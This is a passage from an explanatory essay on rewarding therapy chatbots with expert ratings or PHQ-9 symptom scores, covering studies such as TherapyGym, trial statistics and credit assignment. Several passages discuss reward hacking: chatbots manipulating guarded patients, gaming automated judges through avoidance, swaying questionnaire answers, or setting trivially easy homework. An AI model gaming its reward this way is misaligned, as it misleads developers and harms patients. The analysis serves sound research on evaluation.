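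The Stanford team behind *TherapyGym* based its reward on a scale that supervisors use to rate cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a treatment that works on the thoughts and habits that keep a problem going. The scale covers skills such as setting an agenda, pacing the session and assigning homework, each rated from 0 to 6. Two licensed CBT practitioners rated sample conversations, and the team dropped two of the eleven skills because the practitioners agreed too little about them. A language model then took over the rating, and the reward for a ten-turn conversation was

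R = (sum of the nine skill ratings) / 6 − 0.1 × (number of safety violations).

The safety violations were giving medical advice and failing to respond to a crisis, to abuse or to trouble coping with daily life. The penalty is surprisingly small. Ignoring a crisis lowers the chatbot's reward by as much as a 0.6-point drop in its homework rating. But the average violation rate, as scored by the automated judge, was 0.13 after training with the penalty and 0.43 after training without it.

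The team trained a small open model. The large gains in skill and safety described earlier are based on ratings by the two practitioners, who scored 20 conversations from each version without knowing which was which. By their count, the chatbot failed to address a crisis in 20% of conversations after training, down from 50%, but it still failed to address abuse in 20%. The *TherapyGym* project page gives an example of how the two versions differ in style. When a simulated patient wondered whether keeping everything at a distance was making the isolation worse, the untrained model answered that loneliness was understandable and healing takes time. The trained model suggested sitting with someone named Ivan for five minutes that week without talking.

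The psychiatric intake study by Schmidgall and colleagues used a tougher test, with 32 psychiatrists playing the patients. Together they played each of 60 cases twice, once with the trained model and once with the untrained one. Another 15 psychiatrists rated the transcripts without knowing which model had done the interview. The trained model scored higher in 46 of the 60 pairs. On a five-point scale of clinical skill, where 3 means satisfactory, it averaged 3.04 and the untrained model averaged 2.32. Raters judged its list of possible diagnoses appropriate in 68% of interviews, compared with 33% for the untrained model.

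These are good results for a model trained only on simulated patients, but they are weaker on what matters most in therapy. Of 18 clinical skills, only fostering the relationship showed no significant gain. The trained model recommended comprehensive and appropriate treatment in fewer than half of the interviews. In a separate set of 256 simulated cases designed to provoke mistakes, it failed to send patients to urgent care when needed in 12.9% of cases, down from 30.5%. Schmidgall and colleagues also warn that rewarding a model for getting guarded patients to open up could lead it to manipulative shortcuts. Scoring conversations instead of symptoms shortens the time in which manipulation can increase the reward, but does not eliminate it.

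A smaller study suggests that how a model learns from good examples also matters. In *The Thinking Therapist*, Tahir (2025) selected the best 50 of 100 artificial transcripts of acceptance and commitment therapy, which helps people relate differently to painful thoughts. Training a small model to imitate these transcripts lowered its score for fidelity to the therapy from 26.3 to 22.1. A method that trains on preferences raised the score to 29.5. A language model did the scoring, and the patients were again simulated.

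None of these three studies involved real patients or measured symptoms weeks later. They show that experts' standards can shape how a chatbot conducts a conversation. Whether people then get better depends on how well those standards predict recovery.

### How well ratings predict recovery

The main objection to expert ratings is that they may reward what looks like good therapy, whether or not it helps anyone. *TherapyGym* reports scores that support this concern. Its automated judge gave the trained chatbot an average skill score of 0.59, but gave only 0.41 to real counselling sessions that outside raters had classed as high quality. A small model is unlikely to have become the better therapist after a few hundred training updates. The comparison is rough because the human counsellors may not have been doing CBT, but a high score evidently depends on something other than being good at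 helping people.

In a more direct example, *When Clients Stop Following*, Qin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 19 chatbots counsel simulated clients who resisted by arguing or avoiding the subject. An automated judge gave the highest marks to general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4, but they earned them largely by retreating to safe explanations and requests for information, so the clients' resistance hardly came up. Qin and colleagues conclude that such judges reward fluency and avoidance. They were also promoting their own chatbot, which the judge scored lower on most measures, so they had a motive to find fault with the judge.

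In the intake study, the automated rater preferred the trained model in 55 of the 60 pairs, and the psychiatrists preferred it in 46. They agreed on the better interview in 68% of pairs, slightly less than the 72% expected by chance given how often each favoured the trained model. An automated rater can therefore be right about which model is better overall but be a poor guide to which conversation went better. The Stanford team got a better result when they tested their judge, finding that adding CBT jargon or making replies longer did not raise its scores.

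Human experts may do better, and psychotherapy researchers have studied this for decades. They usually separate adherence from competence. *Systematic literature review and meta-analysis of the relationship between adherence, competence* (Collyer, Eisler and Woolgar, 2019) defines adherence as how accurately a therapist carries out the elements of a treatment, and competence as how skilfully. Adherence seems to matter little. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy* cites a meta-analysis of therapy for children and adolescents in which adherence accounted for less than 1% of the differences in outcome.

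The evidence on competence is mixed. *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* summarises several meta-analyses, whose correlations appear in the first column below. The last column converts each correlation into the expected difference in PHQ-9 points between patients whose therapists' competence ratings are one standard deviation apart, again using the standard deviation of 5.8 from the British antidepressant trial.

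| Correlation of competence with outcome | Therapies | Share of differences in outcome | PHQ-9 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | CBT for depression | 14% | 2.2 |
| 0.24 | CBT for mixed disorders | 6% | 1.4 |
| 0.17 | Various | 3% | 1.0 |
| 0.03 to 0.07 (not significant) | Various | under 1% | 0.2 to 0.4 |

For a chatbot that treats depression with CBT, a gain of two points on the PHQ-9 would be worthwhile, but a fifth of a point would not. Studies disagree about how well ratings of a therapist's competence predict improvement. Ginzburg, Bohn and colleagues (2012), in *Treatment specific competence predicts outcome in cognitive therapy for social anxiety disorder*, found that competence strongly predicted improvement when trained raters watched two sessions per patient and used a scale written for that treatment. *The influence of therapy quality on outcomes from behavioural activation*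 describes a study by Branson and colleagues that found no steady relationship, although the most competent tenth of therapists had the best outcomes and the least competent tenth the worst. If that pattern is general, ratings would be more useful for screening out bad therapy than for telling decent therapy from excellent therapy.

None of these correlations applies directly to a chatbot. They may be too low, because therapists in trials have usually had similar training and differ less from one another than a chatbot differs from its earlier versions. They may also be too high, because a cooperative patient who was going to recover anyway makes a therapist look skilful. More importantly, a chatbot, unlike the therapists, is trained by a program that searches for whatever raises its ratings, so it may find ways to score well that no therapist ever used. We could then learn little about the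 chatbot from a correlation among therapists.

Expert ratings seem to be a modest guide to symptoms, with the best support for CBT and depression. A developer who trains a chatbot on them could easily produce one that clinicians rate highly but that helps users no more than its predecessor did. The developer could not detect this from ratings alone, so the proposal depends on testing the chatbot with questionnaires.

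### Choosing between finished versions

The case for keeping the PHQ-9 out of training is much the same as for the thorough tests in the code-writing experiment. Those tests exposed the bad code because the model had never been rewarded for passing them. If clinicians' ratings of a chatbot go up but its users' symptoms improve no more than before, the developer learns that the ratings left something out. If the PHQ-9 had been the reward, the developer would need another measure to tell whether falling scores meant fewer symptoms.

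A developer will also want to act on the test results. One compromise is to train several versions on expert ratings, assign users to them at random, and release the version whose users improve most. This is still optimization, because the developer is using questionnaire scores to choose the chatbot. Selection alone can have a large effect. Uesato and colleagues had a model write 96 solutions to each problem. Using a reward model to help pick one, instead of taking a majority vote, reduced wrong answers from 22.3% to 14.8% without any change to the model that wrote the solutions.

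That was a fresh choice for every problem, though. Choosing one chatbot for everybody transmits very little information. Picking one of eight versions settles as much as three yes-or-no questions, so at most

log₂ 8 = 3 bits

pass from the questionnaires to the released chatbot. By comparison, a change in PHQ-9 score can take 55 values, from −27 to 27, which is up to 5.8 bits per user. Training on 10,000 users could draw on up to 58,000 bits. Noise makes the usable amount far smaller, but it leaves room to build up an elaborate way of influencing answers, piece by piece. Three bits do not.

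Three bits are still enough to pick out the one version in eight that happens to sway people's answers. A developer who repeats the choice every month for two years passes on up to 72 bits, and if each month's candidates are variations on the last winner, this becomes a slow form of training on the questionnaire. A developer who reads the results and redesigns the chatbot in response may pass on more than this count suggests. The compromise therefore works best with few candidates and few rounds.

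Even a single round has a statistical trap, known as the winner's curse. Suppose all eight versions are equally good and improve users' scores by four points on average. Individual improvements vary with a standard deviation of six points, and 100 users try each version. The average for each version then has a standard error of 6/√100 = 0.6 points, and the eight results might be

3.9, 4.5, 3.2, 4.9, 4.1, 3.6, 4.2 and 3.4.

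The fourth version scores highest, at 4.9, but only by chance, since all eight versions are equally effective. Its 1.7-point lead over the third passes the usual test of significance if one compares only those two. On average, the highest score among eight equally effective versions will be about 1.42 standard errors above the true value, or 0.85 points here. With 1,000 users per version, the exaggeration shrinks to about 0.27 points.

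Choosing the version with the best results is still worthwhile if the versions really differ. Suppose their true effects vary with a standard deviation of half a point. With 100 users each, the chosen version will on average appear about 1.1 points better than a typical version but actually be about 0.45 points better. The developer gains something by releasing it, but would badly mislead people by advertising its measured advantage.

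A fresh trial corrects this if the developer assigns new users at random to the winner or to the chatbot already in use, and reports only the new results. Luck in the first trial does not carry over to the new users, so in the example with eight equal versions, the winner's expected improvement drops from 4.9 to 4 points. The correction fails if the developer keeps running fresh trials until one comes out well, so the developer has to fix the plan and the number of trials in advance.

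The fresh trial also needs about 565 users with follow-up scores for each of the two chatbots to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of one point. Even then, it corrects only for luck in the original choice. If the winning version lowers scores by changing how people fill in the form, it will do the same with the new users and win again. To catch that, the developer would have to add a measure that wasn't used to choose the winner, such as interviews by clinicians who don't know which chatbot each person used.

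## Can one score weeks later show which replies helped?

A trial of two finished chatbots uses the PHQ-9 to find out which one's users improve more. Training uses the same questionnaire to work out which of the hundreds of replies to each user are worth repeating. The standard method gets this right on average if enough users return their forms. Its short derivation shows why it needs so many users.

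### The same reward for every reply

Write s_t for the conversation up to the chatbot's t-th reply, a_t for the reply itself and π(a_t | s_t) for the probability that the policy gives it. The probability P of a whole six-week course is then a long product: the probability of the user's first message, times that of the first reply, times that of her second message, and so on to the end. The average reward is

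J = Σ P(course) × R(course),

where the sum runs over every course that could happen. The developer wants to adjust the model's parameters, the many numbers that determine π, in the direction that raises J fastest. This direction is the gradient of J, written ∇J. Because ∇P equals P × ∇ log P,

∇J = Σ P(course) × R(course) × ∇ log P(course).

The right-hand side is an average over courses, so a developer can estimate it from a sample of real users. The logarithm turns the long product into a sum, and the terms for the user's messages drop out, because what she writes next depends on her and the conversation so far and not directly on the parameters. With the reference value b subtracted from the reward, one user's contribution to the estimate is

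g = (R − b) × Σ ∇ log π(a_t | s_t),

with one term in the sum for each reply. Subtracting b reduces the noise without biasing the estimate. The probabilities of all possible replies always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero, and anything that multiplies them all equally averages out.

Each term in the sum is the parameter change that would make one reply more probable, and the formula multiplies every term by the same R − b. This is why, in the earlier example, both the question that got the woman talking and the clumsy reassurance became more probable.

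Separating the effects of the question and the reassurance requires data from other users' courses. Suppose the question increases a user's improvement by one point, the reassurance reduces it by one point, and each appears in half of all courses, independently of the other.

| Question asked | Clumsy reassurance | Improvement | R − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 5 | +1 |
| Yes | Yes | 4 | 0 |
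| No | No | 4 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 3 | −1 |

Courses with the question end half a point above average, and courses with the reassurance end half a point below. Over many users, training therefore makes the chatbot more likely to ask the question and less likely to offer the reassurance, although no single course shows which reply helped.

### How many users it takes

The table leaves out everything else that affects a user's score. Suppose that symptom change varies between users with a standard deviation of 4.9 points, a little less than the six points assumed earlier for the test of eight versions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d points between two policies, at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs

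n = 2 × 4.9² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

completed follow-ups for each policy. A difference ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many users.

| True difference in PHQ-9 points | Completed follow-ups per policy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 380 |
| 0.5 | 1,500 |
| 0.05 | 150,000 |
| 0.0056 | 12 million |

The last row is based on the length of a real course. Hull and colleagues report that users of Ash spent an average of nine hours with it. At one reply a minute, that is about 540 replies. If those replies together improved a user's score by three points, the average reply contributed 0.0056 points.

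Averages may exaggerate the problem, because a few replies could account for most of the improvement. A single question that changed the score by a whole point would stand out after a few hundred users. Replies also share habits, and a model that learns to ask more open questions will do so in thousands of conversations. Still, Hull and colleagues analysed only 305 users, a fifth of what a developer would need for one policy just to detect a half-point difference.

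The same noise affects training, even though training doesn't involve significance tests. With 100 users per policy, a policy that is truly half a point better than another has the better average score about 76% of the time. If it is 0.05 points better, that drops to 53%, so training on the averages would favor the worse policy almost as often as the better one.

The questionnaire's retest noise, worked out earlier as 3.3 to 4.2 points, would alone account for between half and three quarters of the variance here. Life events also add noise. Suppose one user in ten loses a job or a parent during the six weeks and ends up six points worse than she otherwise would have. These events would contribute about an eighth of the variance, and each would lower the reward for every reply the user received, including those she read before the event.

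With enough users this evens out, because bad news is about equally common under either policy. The method also gives some protection against blaming a reply for the event that prompted it. After a death, the chatbot will offer condolences, and courses that include condolences will tend to end badly. But the formula in effect compares the replies the policy could have given at that point in the conversation, and the user would have been grieving after any of them. So on average, training does not teach the chatbot to stop offering condolences. This protection depends on the program drawing its replies at random from the policy. Human therapists don't choose their words that way, which makes their transcripts harder to learn from.

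### How much therapists differ

Studies of human therapy give a rough idea of how large the signal could be. Researchers estimate how much of the variation in patients' outcomes lies between therapists rather than between patients of the same therapist. *Effects of the therapist's statements on the patient's outcome*, a systematic review, cites a meta-analysis of 45 studies that put this share at 5%. *Therapist effects in real-world rehabilitation outcomes* gives 3% to 10% as the plausible range.

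Estimates from individual studies vary more widely. In *Heterogeneity of Treatment Outcomes Across Therapists and Sites*, Petter, Schumacher and colleagues (2025) estimated that therapists accounted for 1.1% of the variance in outcomes, with an uncertainty range of zero to 8.1%, among 79 therapists who treated chronic depression in a German trial. In *Differential between-therapist effects in more versus less standardized therapies for depression*, therapists accounted for 16% of the variance in psychodynamic therapy, which explores a patient's feelings and relationships fairly freely, but only 2% to 6% in the more standardised CBT.

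Ali, Littlewood and colleagues (2014), in *Heterogeneity in Patient-Reported Outcomes following Low-Intensity Mental Health Interventions*, studied the kind of care that most resembles a chatbot's. The 1,376 patients in Leeds received guided self-help and other brief support from 38 therapists and filled in the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 at every session. Differences between therapists explained 0% to 1.3% of the variance in outcomes.

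These shares convert roughly into PHQ-9 points. If therapists account for a share p of the variance, a therapist who is one standard deviation better than average improves scores by an extra √p × 4.9 points.

| Setting | Share due to therapists | Extra PHQ-9 points | Patients per therapist needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief support in Leeds | up to 1.3% | up to 0.6 | 1,200 or more |
| German depression trial | 1.1% | 0.5 | 1,400 |
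| Meta-analysis of 45 studies | 5% | 1.1 | 310 |
| Psychodynamic therapy | 16% | 2.0 | 100 |

A therapist's effect on the score comes from everything she does over the whole treatment. If replacing her with a noticeably better colleague changes the score by about a point, changing one of her sentences must usually change it by far less.

One result still favours rewarding outcomes. In *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care*, differences between therapists accounted for an unusually high 17% of the variance in PHQ-9 scores (uncertainty range 7% to 36%), but ratings of the therapists' adherence and competence explained almost none of the variation in their patients' outcomes. Some therapists apparently did better for reasons the raters missed, which a reward based on symptoms could in principle capture.

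### Looking for the helpful words in transcripts

Studies of transcripts come closer to the level of single replies. Ewbank, Cummins and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Association Between Psychotherapy Content and Clinical Outcomes Using Deep Learning*, analysed typed CBT sessions with 14,899 patients in England. They trained a model to sort what therapists wrote into 24 categories, then tested whether the amount in each category was related to reliable improvement on the PHQ-9 and GAD-7. More use of CBT's techniques for changing thoughts and habits was associated with higher odds of improvement (an odds ratio of 1.11), and more talk unrelated to therapy was associated with lower odds (0.89). For a patient with a 50% chance of improving, an odds ratio of 1.11 corresponds to a chance of about 53%.

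The study showed that a computer could find a link between therapists' words and questionnaire scores at this scale. Later work has used far more data without finding a strong link. *Outcomes in Mental Health Counseling From Conversational Content With Transformer-Based Machine Learning* (Imel, Tanana and colleagues, 2024) examined 20.6 million messages between 166,644 clients and nearly 5,000 therapists on the therapy app Talkspace. It measured how closely the therapists' techniques and the conversation topics together tracked each outcome.

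| Outcome | Multiple correlation | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with treatment | 0.46 | 21% |
| Weeks in counselling | 0.43 | 18% |
| Change in PHQ-8 score | 0.13 | 1.7% |

Message content accounted for about twelve times as much of the variance in satisfaction as in symptom change. Satisfaction is therefore a much clearer signal to train on, which helps explain why some developers reward it. The gap also suggests that satisfaction and recovery depend on rather different things.

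Even the weak link with symptoms may not be causal, because therapists adapt to their clients. Zhang, Goldberg and colleagues (2025), in *Association of Machine Learning Rated Supportive Counseling Skills with Psychotherapy Outcome*, used a program to rate 845,953 statements by 48 therapists at a university counselling centre. Therapists who asked more open questions and more often reflected back what clients had said had clients who improved more. But among clients of the same therapist, those who got more questions and reflections did not improve more. Good therapists may use these skills more without the skills being why their clients improve, although 610 clients are too few to rule out a small effect. The therapists' empathy also varied with how severe a client's symptoms were at the start, so a simple analysis could confuse the effect of the therapist's words with the effect of those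 initial symptoms.

### A system that learned from patients

The closest working precedent is a program for veterans with chronic back pain, which used reinforcement learning to decide how much of a therapist's time each patient got. *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools* (Piette, Krein and colleagues, 2016) describes the plan for the program, which would recommend a long telephone session with a therapist, a 15-minute one or a recorded message from the therapist every week for ten weeks. Patients would report their progress daily by answering an automated call.

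Piette and colleagues intended to reward only the number of steps on a patient's pedometer, because they wanted an objective measure that CBT aims to improve. The reward in the trial's data was broader. According to Gajane, Newman and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Gender Fairness in Machine Learning-driven Personalized Care for Chronic Pain*, it was

r = change in steps (0 to 0.5) + pain interference score (0 to 0.5) − charge for therapist time.

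The interference score came from two questions about how much pain interfered with the patient's life. The reward formula subtracted 0.06 for a 45-minute session, 0.02 for a 15-minute one and nothing for a recording, so a long session had to help slightly more than a recording to receive the same reward.

The algorithm, LinUCB, used a separate formula for each type of session to predict the reward from facts about the patient's week, such as sleep, pain and practice of CBT skills. It added a margin for uncertainty to each prediction and chose the type with the highest total, so it sometimes picked types it had little data on. Each choice had its own reward, so the program did not have to divide one result at the end of treatment among ten earlier decisions.

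The trial ran from 2017 to 2020 with 278 patients. Its main outcome was a back-pain disability questionnaire scored from 0 to 24, which was not part of the reward. According to the abstract, reprinted by Neuroscience News, the two groups did about equally well after three months. After six months, 37% of patients in the program had improved by a clinically meaningful amount, compared with 19% of those offered ten 45-minute sessions. The program used less than half as much therapist time, and *Artificial Intelligence May Help More Patients Access Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy for Chronic Pain* (Psychiatric News, 2022) puts the figure at 30%.

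This is evidence that a system can learn from patients' progress without making their care worse, but it doesn't show that the learning produced the benefit. Patients in the program also got daily calls, and more of them completed the ten weeks (82% versus 57%). A fixed timetable of shorter sessions with the same daily calls might have worked just as well.

The program's task was also far easier than a chatbot's. It had three types of session to choose from, and about 160 patients with nine or ten choices each provided some 1,500 decisions, or roughly 500 per type if it used them equally. A 50-word reply from a vocabulary of 50,000 words can take about 10²³⁵ forms. Nearly all are nonsense that a language model already avoids, but it will still hardly ever give the same long reply to the same conversation twice. It has to learn which features the successful replies shared, without a list of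 features to consider. Even with three options, data on small groups was a concern. Nine in ten of the patients were men, and when Gajane and colleagues reran the algorithm on the trial's data, the choice of facts it used affected how well it served women compared with men.

### Dividing the reward with predictions

A value model tries to give a chatbot what the pain program had, a separate reward for each step. Suppose the model predicts that a user will improve by 4 points when she starts, by 5 after week two and by 3 after week four, and she ends up improving by 6. The program credits the replies in each period with the change in the prediction:

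(5 − 4) + (3 − 5) + (6 − 3) = 1 − 2 + 3 = 2.

The total is still R − b, with the first prediction as b, but the replies of weeks three and four now get −2 instead of +2. The prediction may have dropped because she lost her job, not because of those replies, but the drop no longer counts against the conversations of week one.

The method assumes that the value model can estimate how much a reply changes a user's prospects, which is much harder than predicting who will recover. In *Deep learning for the prediction of clinical outcomes in internet-delivered CBT*, Prasad, Chien and colleagues (2023) worked on predicting outcomes for 45,876 clients of an online programme from their reported symptoms and their use of the platform. Such a model can be accurate just by learning that people who improve early tend to have good outcomes. It could then give two different replies to the same message almost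 the same score, even if one would help more, and its average accuracy would not reveal the problem.

Models also cannot predict random variation in the final questionnaire score. If that variation has a standard deviation of 3.3 points, predicting everything else perfectly would only reduce the follow-ups needed per policy from 1,500 to about 680.

Potential-based shaping is a way of adding intermediate rewards without changing what the model should ultimately learn. The developer chooses a function Φ that estimates how promising a situation is, such as the value model's prediction, and adds a bonus after each step of

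γ × Φ(new situation) − Φ(old situation),

where γ is the discount factor, here 1, and Φ is zero once the course ends. Over a whole course, the bonuses cancel until only −Φ(start) is left. That amount is the same for every policy, so the policy that was best without the bonuses is still best with them. A careless bonus has no such guarantee. If a chatbot earned a point whenever a user's mood rose and lost nothing when it fell, it could collect more by letting her mood swing up and down than by keeping it steady.

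Anderson and colleagues recommend shaping for this reason, but add that it helps only with credit assignment. The developer still has to decide which outcome to aim for. Shaping also removes only some of the noise. If the program adds up all the rewards that follow a reply, the bonuses in between cancel, and the reply is credited with R − Φ(s_t), which still contains all the noise in the final score.

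To keep a job loss in week five from changing the reward for a reply in week one, the program has to stop adding up rewards soon after the reply and rely on the prediction, Φ, for the rest. But then the guarantee no longer holds, and a reply that raises the prediction without helping the user gets as much reward as one that raises it by helping. The developer has to choose between a noisy reward and one that is only as accurate as the prediction.

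### Early measures that stop working

Another way to shorten the wait is to reward a surrogate outcome, an early measurement that stands in for the later one. Anderson and colleagues describe the easiest kind to measure, which a rater can score from a single reply. For example, the rater could judge whether the reply helps the user live with uncertainty, invites her to see another person's side, or offers support without endorsing her interpretation. They point out that researchers would still have to check these markers against outcomes that matter.

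A user's mood a few hours later is closer to the symptoms themselves, but it can be just as weak a signal of which messages helped. *Personalizing digital mental health* (Figueroa, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed a trial in which 373 adults received text messages for 60 days. Each day, a computer chose at random between sending one of six kinds of CBT-style advice and sending no message, then three hours later asked for a mood rating from 1 to 9. On average, no kind of advice raised mood by more than 0.06 points compared with no message, and none of the effects was statistically significant. The results are precise enough to make an average effect above about 0.16 points unlikely for any of the six.

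Some messages seemed to help people in poorer health in the morning, but the researchers tested many such combinations. A stock text about taking breaks from social media is also a weaker intervention than a reply to something the user has just said. *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning* (Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in the wider trial, an algorithm that chose messages to raise daily mood did not reduce depression scores significantly more than random messages did.

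A surrogate can also predict the outcome well but fail once a program trains on it. Suppose 100 users start using a chatbot, and 50 of them are already recovering for other reasons, such as a new job. Those 50 will improve by seven points and the rest by one. After the first week, 40 of the recovering users and ten of the others say they feel hopeful.

| After week one | Recovering users | Other users | Average improvement by week six |
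|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful | 40 | 10 | 5.8 |
| Not hopeful | 10 | 40 | 2.2 |

Hope in week one predicts an extra 3.6 points of improvement, so the developer uses it as an early reward. The chatbot learns an upbeat manner that leaves all 100 users hopeful. Their average improvement is still four points, because hope was a sign of recovery and didn't cause it. The earlier relationship between hope and improvement would have predicted 5.8.

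A surrogate can fail even if it contributes to recovery. Completing homework between sessions may well help people with depression, but a chatbot rewarded for completed homework could learn to set tasks so easy that everyone finishes them, such as opening the curtains.

Hull and colleagues found that people who used the Ash chatbot more, and those who felt a stronger working relationship with it, tended to improve more. But the study had no control arm, and people may use an app more because they already feel better. If so, training the chatbot to increase use would do little for their symptoms.

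A developer can test a surrogate by randomly assigning users to several versions of the chatbot and checking whether the versions that raise the surrogate also lower PHQ-9 scores by the expected amount. The test needs about as many completed questionnaires as the surrogate was supposed to save. The developer also has to repeat the test after further training, because the chatbot may have found a way to raise the surrogate that none of the tested versions used.

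### Comparing whole courses and making fewer choices

Anderson and colleagues' most expensive suggestion is to compare whole courses of conversations and train the model to prefer those that ended better, so that nobody has to work out which reply made the difference. For instance, a developer could pair two users who both started with a score of 16 and prefer the course of the one who finished with a lower score.

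Comparing two users' courses does not solve the credit assignment problem, because the preferred course still contains some bad replies. It also assumes that the two users were comparable in everything that affects recovery, although they are only known to share a score. If one policy is half a point better on average, its user will have the better result in only about 53% of pairs. Recording only which user did better also leaves out the size of the difference, so detecting that advantage takes about 2,400 pairs, compared with 1,500 users per policy using the actual scores.

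Making fewer, larger choices helps more. Suppose a habit, such as ending a reply with a question, could occur 100 times in a course, and always doing it would improve scores by half a point compared with never doing it. In ordinary training, the model makes the choice separately for each reply. Most users then get the habit between 40 and 60 times, so their courses differ very little, and detecting the benefit takes about 300,000 users. If the program instead chooses once for each user, half of them get the habit every time and half never do, and detecting the same benefit takes about 3,000 users in total.

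The pain program chose the type of session and left the wording to therapists. A therapy chatbot could also use PHQ-9 scores to choose between a few plans, such as one focused on sleep, one on activity and one on difficult relationships, while clinicians' ratings trained the wording. Testing four plans with 1,500 completed follow-ups each would take 6,000 users, somewhat more to account for the number of comparisons, and many more if most people never return the second form. A popular app could recruit that many. But someone would have to propose the plans first, so the chatbot could never use the scores to discover a helpful way of talking that nobody had thought of.

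## How much improvement would have come anyway?

A chatbot trained on symptom change is rewarded for the full six-point drop in the woman's PHQ-9 score, from 16 to 10, but her score would probably have dropped somewhat without the app.

One reason is that the form is noisy. A score of 16 can come from someone who usually scores 15 and filled in the form on a bad day, or from someone who usually scores 17 and filled it in on a good day. If the average user scores about 11, more people usually score 15 than 17, so bad days account for more of the 16s than good days do. When everyone with a 16 fills in the form again, their average will be a little lower, even if nobody feels any different. This is regression to the mean. If the group's average m and its spread stay the same, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of r, then

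expected later score = m + r × (starting score − m).

If m is 11 and r is 0.84, the retest correlation that Kroenke and colleagues found, someone who starts at 16 should score 11 + 0.84 × 5 = 15.2 the next time, a fall of 0.8 points. Someone who starts at 6 should rise to 6.8.

Natural recovery is different, because the person really gets better. A bad month at work ends, or an episode of depression lifts without treatment. Over several weeks, this recovery is hard to separate from noise in the scores. People tend to look for help when they feel worse than usual, and someone who signs up in her worst week will often feel better a month later whatever she does in between. The formula still applies to people like her, but with a lower r, because scores six weeks apart usually correlate less than scores two days apart. A developer could estimate the part due to noise by asking users to fill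 in the form twice, a day or two apart, before the first conversation.

Filling in a questionnaire can also change the scores. Someone who rates her mood every evening may notice that Sundays are the worst and start making plans for them, or she may get bored with the form and tick lower boxes. Expectations affect scores too. A user who believes she is getting treatment may feel more hopeful for that reason alone, while someone on a waiting list may be disappointed and report less improvement than if she had never heard of the study.

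Comparison with a control group removes most of this improvement. If a developer randomly assigns applicants to a chatbot or a waiting list and everybody fills in the same forms, then regression to the mean, natural recovery and the effect of filling in the forms should be about equal in both groups and drop out of the difference between their later scores. That difference still includes the effect of expectation, because people know whether they got the chatbot. To remove that effect too, the developer has to give the control group something they believe in about as much.

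### The StayWell trial

StayWell, the American text-messaging programme, gives an idea of how much a control arm can improve. Arévalo Avalos and colleagues recruited adults through social media advertisements and, partly to find people with worse symptoms, through a portal that matches patients with clinical trials. The final sample had 1,121 people, each randomly assigned to one of three groups for 60 days.

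One group received tips that an algorithm chose from a bank of 192 messages in six categories, such as helpful thinking, tolerating distress and getting on with other people. A daily text also asked for a mood rating from 1 to 9. Every morning, the algorithm updated a separate statistical model for each person. It used the day of the week, the person's average mood over the past week and the recent messages to pick the category and time of day that should produce the highest rating. It could also send no tip. Another group received tips at random, and the control group received only the mood question, with the same reminders and feedback as everyone else.

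| Group | People with both scores | Starting PHQ-8 | PHQ-8 after 60 days | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tips chosen by the algorithm | 313 | 11.52 | 8.38 | 3.14 |
| Random tips | 322 | 10.89 | 8.39 | 2.50 |
| Mood question only | 314 | 10.91 | 8.25 | 2.66 |

People who received no advice improved 85% as much as those whose advice came from the algorithm. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.23), though those on the GAD-7 came close (p = 0.053). This doesn't prove that the algorithm was useless, because the spread of the scores is compatible with anything from a 1.2-point advantage over the mood question to a 0.3-point disadvantage. The researchers also had to remove 97 people because a coding error had kept them from getting the algorithm's messages as intended, which makes the comparison slightly less reliable.

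Arévalo Avalos and colleagues were surprised by how well the control group did, and suggest that the daily mood question may itself be a treatment. Therapists often ask patients to track their moods, and a text at an unpredictable time may prompt people to check in with themselves. *The effect of cognitive behavioral therapy text messages on mood*, an analysis of the programme's earlier phases, also found that ratings improved whichever kind of message people received. But regression to the mean and natural recovery would also improve ratings over the first few weeks. Because everyone in the trial received the mood question, its results can't distinguish these possibilities, and the researchers recommend comparing mood monitoring with no intervention or a waiting list.

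Their other explanation is that the algorithm didn't personalise enough. It learned about each person only from that person's own ratings. Someone in this group received each category of tip about eight times and answered about three quarters of the mood questions, so the algorithm had roughly six ratings per category. Pooling data from everyone might have worked better. But Figueroa and colleagues found that no category of tip noticeably raised average mood in the random group, which suggests there may have been little to learn.

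After seeing these results, the researchers analyzed people with milder and more severe symptoms separately. Among the 403 who started below 10 on the PHQ-8, the algorithm's group improved 1.18 points more than the random group (p = 0.028). Arévalo Avalos and colleagues suggest that milder symptoms may make it easier to act on advice, or that the advice may have been newer to these people. They describe this as a benefit over both other groups, but they report a test only against the random group. The same analysis found no significant differences for people with worse depression, milder anxiety or worse anxiety. Because only one of the four analyses was positive, and the trial found no significant effect overall, the result justifies another trial but not giving the algorithm to people with mild symptoms.

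*A Text Messaging Intervention (StayWell at Home) to Counteract Depression and Anxiety*, an earlier StayWell study, was meant to compare messages chosen by an algorithm with random ones, but because of a coding error, everyone received random ones. Without that comparison, the researchers had only scores from before and after, which could show that people improved but not why.

### Splitting up the fall

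The same subgroups show how strongly the improvement depended on where people started.

| Starting PHQ-8 | People | Average at the start | Average after 60 days | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 546 | 15.18 | 10.72 | 4.45 |
| Below 10 | 403 | 5.59 | 5.11 | 0.47 |
| Everyone | 949 | 11.10 | 8.34 | 2.76 |

At the start, 9.59 points separated the two subgroups, and after 60 days 5.61 did. The later gap is 0.585 of the earlier one, so each extra point at the start went with about 0.415 points of extra improvement:

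expected fall = 2.76 + 0.415 × (starting score − 11.10).

For people who started at 10 or more, this gives a fall of 2.76 + 1.69 = 4.45 points, where 2.76 is the average fall across the whole sample and 1.69 goes with having started high. For people below 10, it gives 2.76 − 2.29 = 0.47. A straight line will always fit two averages, so the match proves nothing. But the means, spreads and test statistic for the whole sample imply nearly the same slope, 0.58, and a correlation of about 0.63 between starting and later scores.

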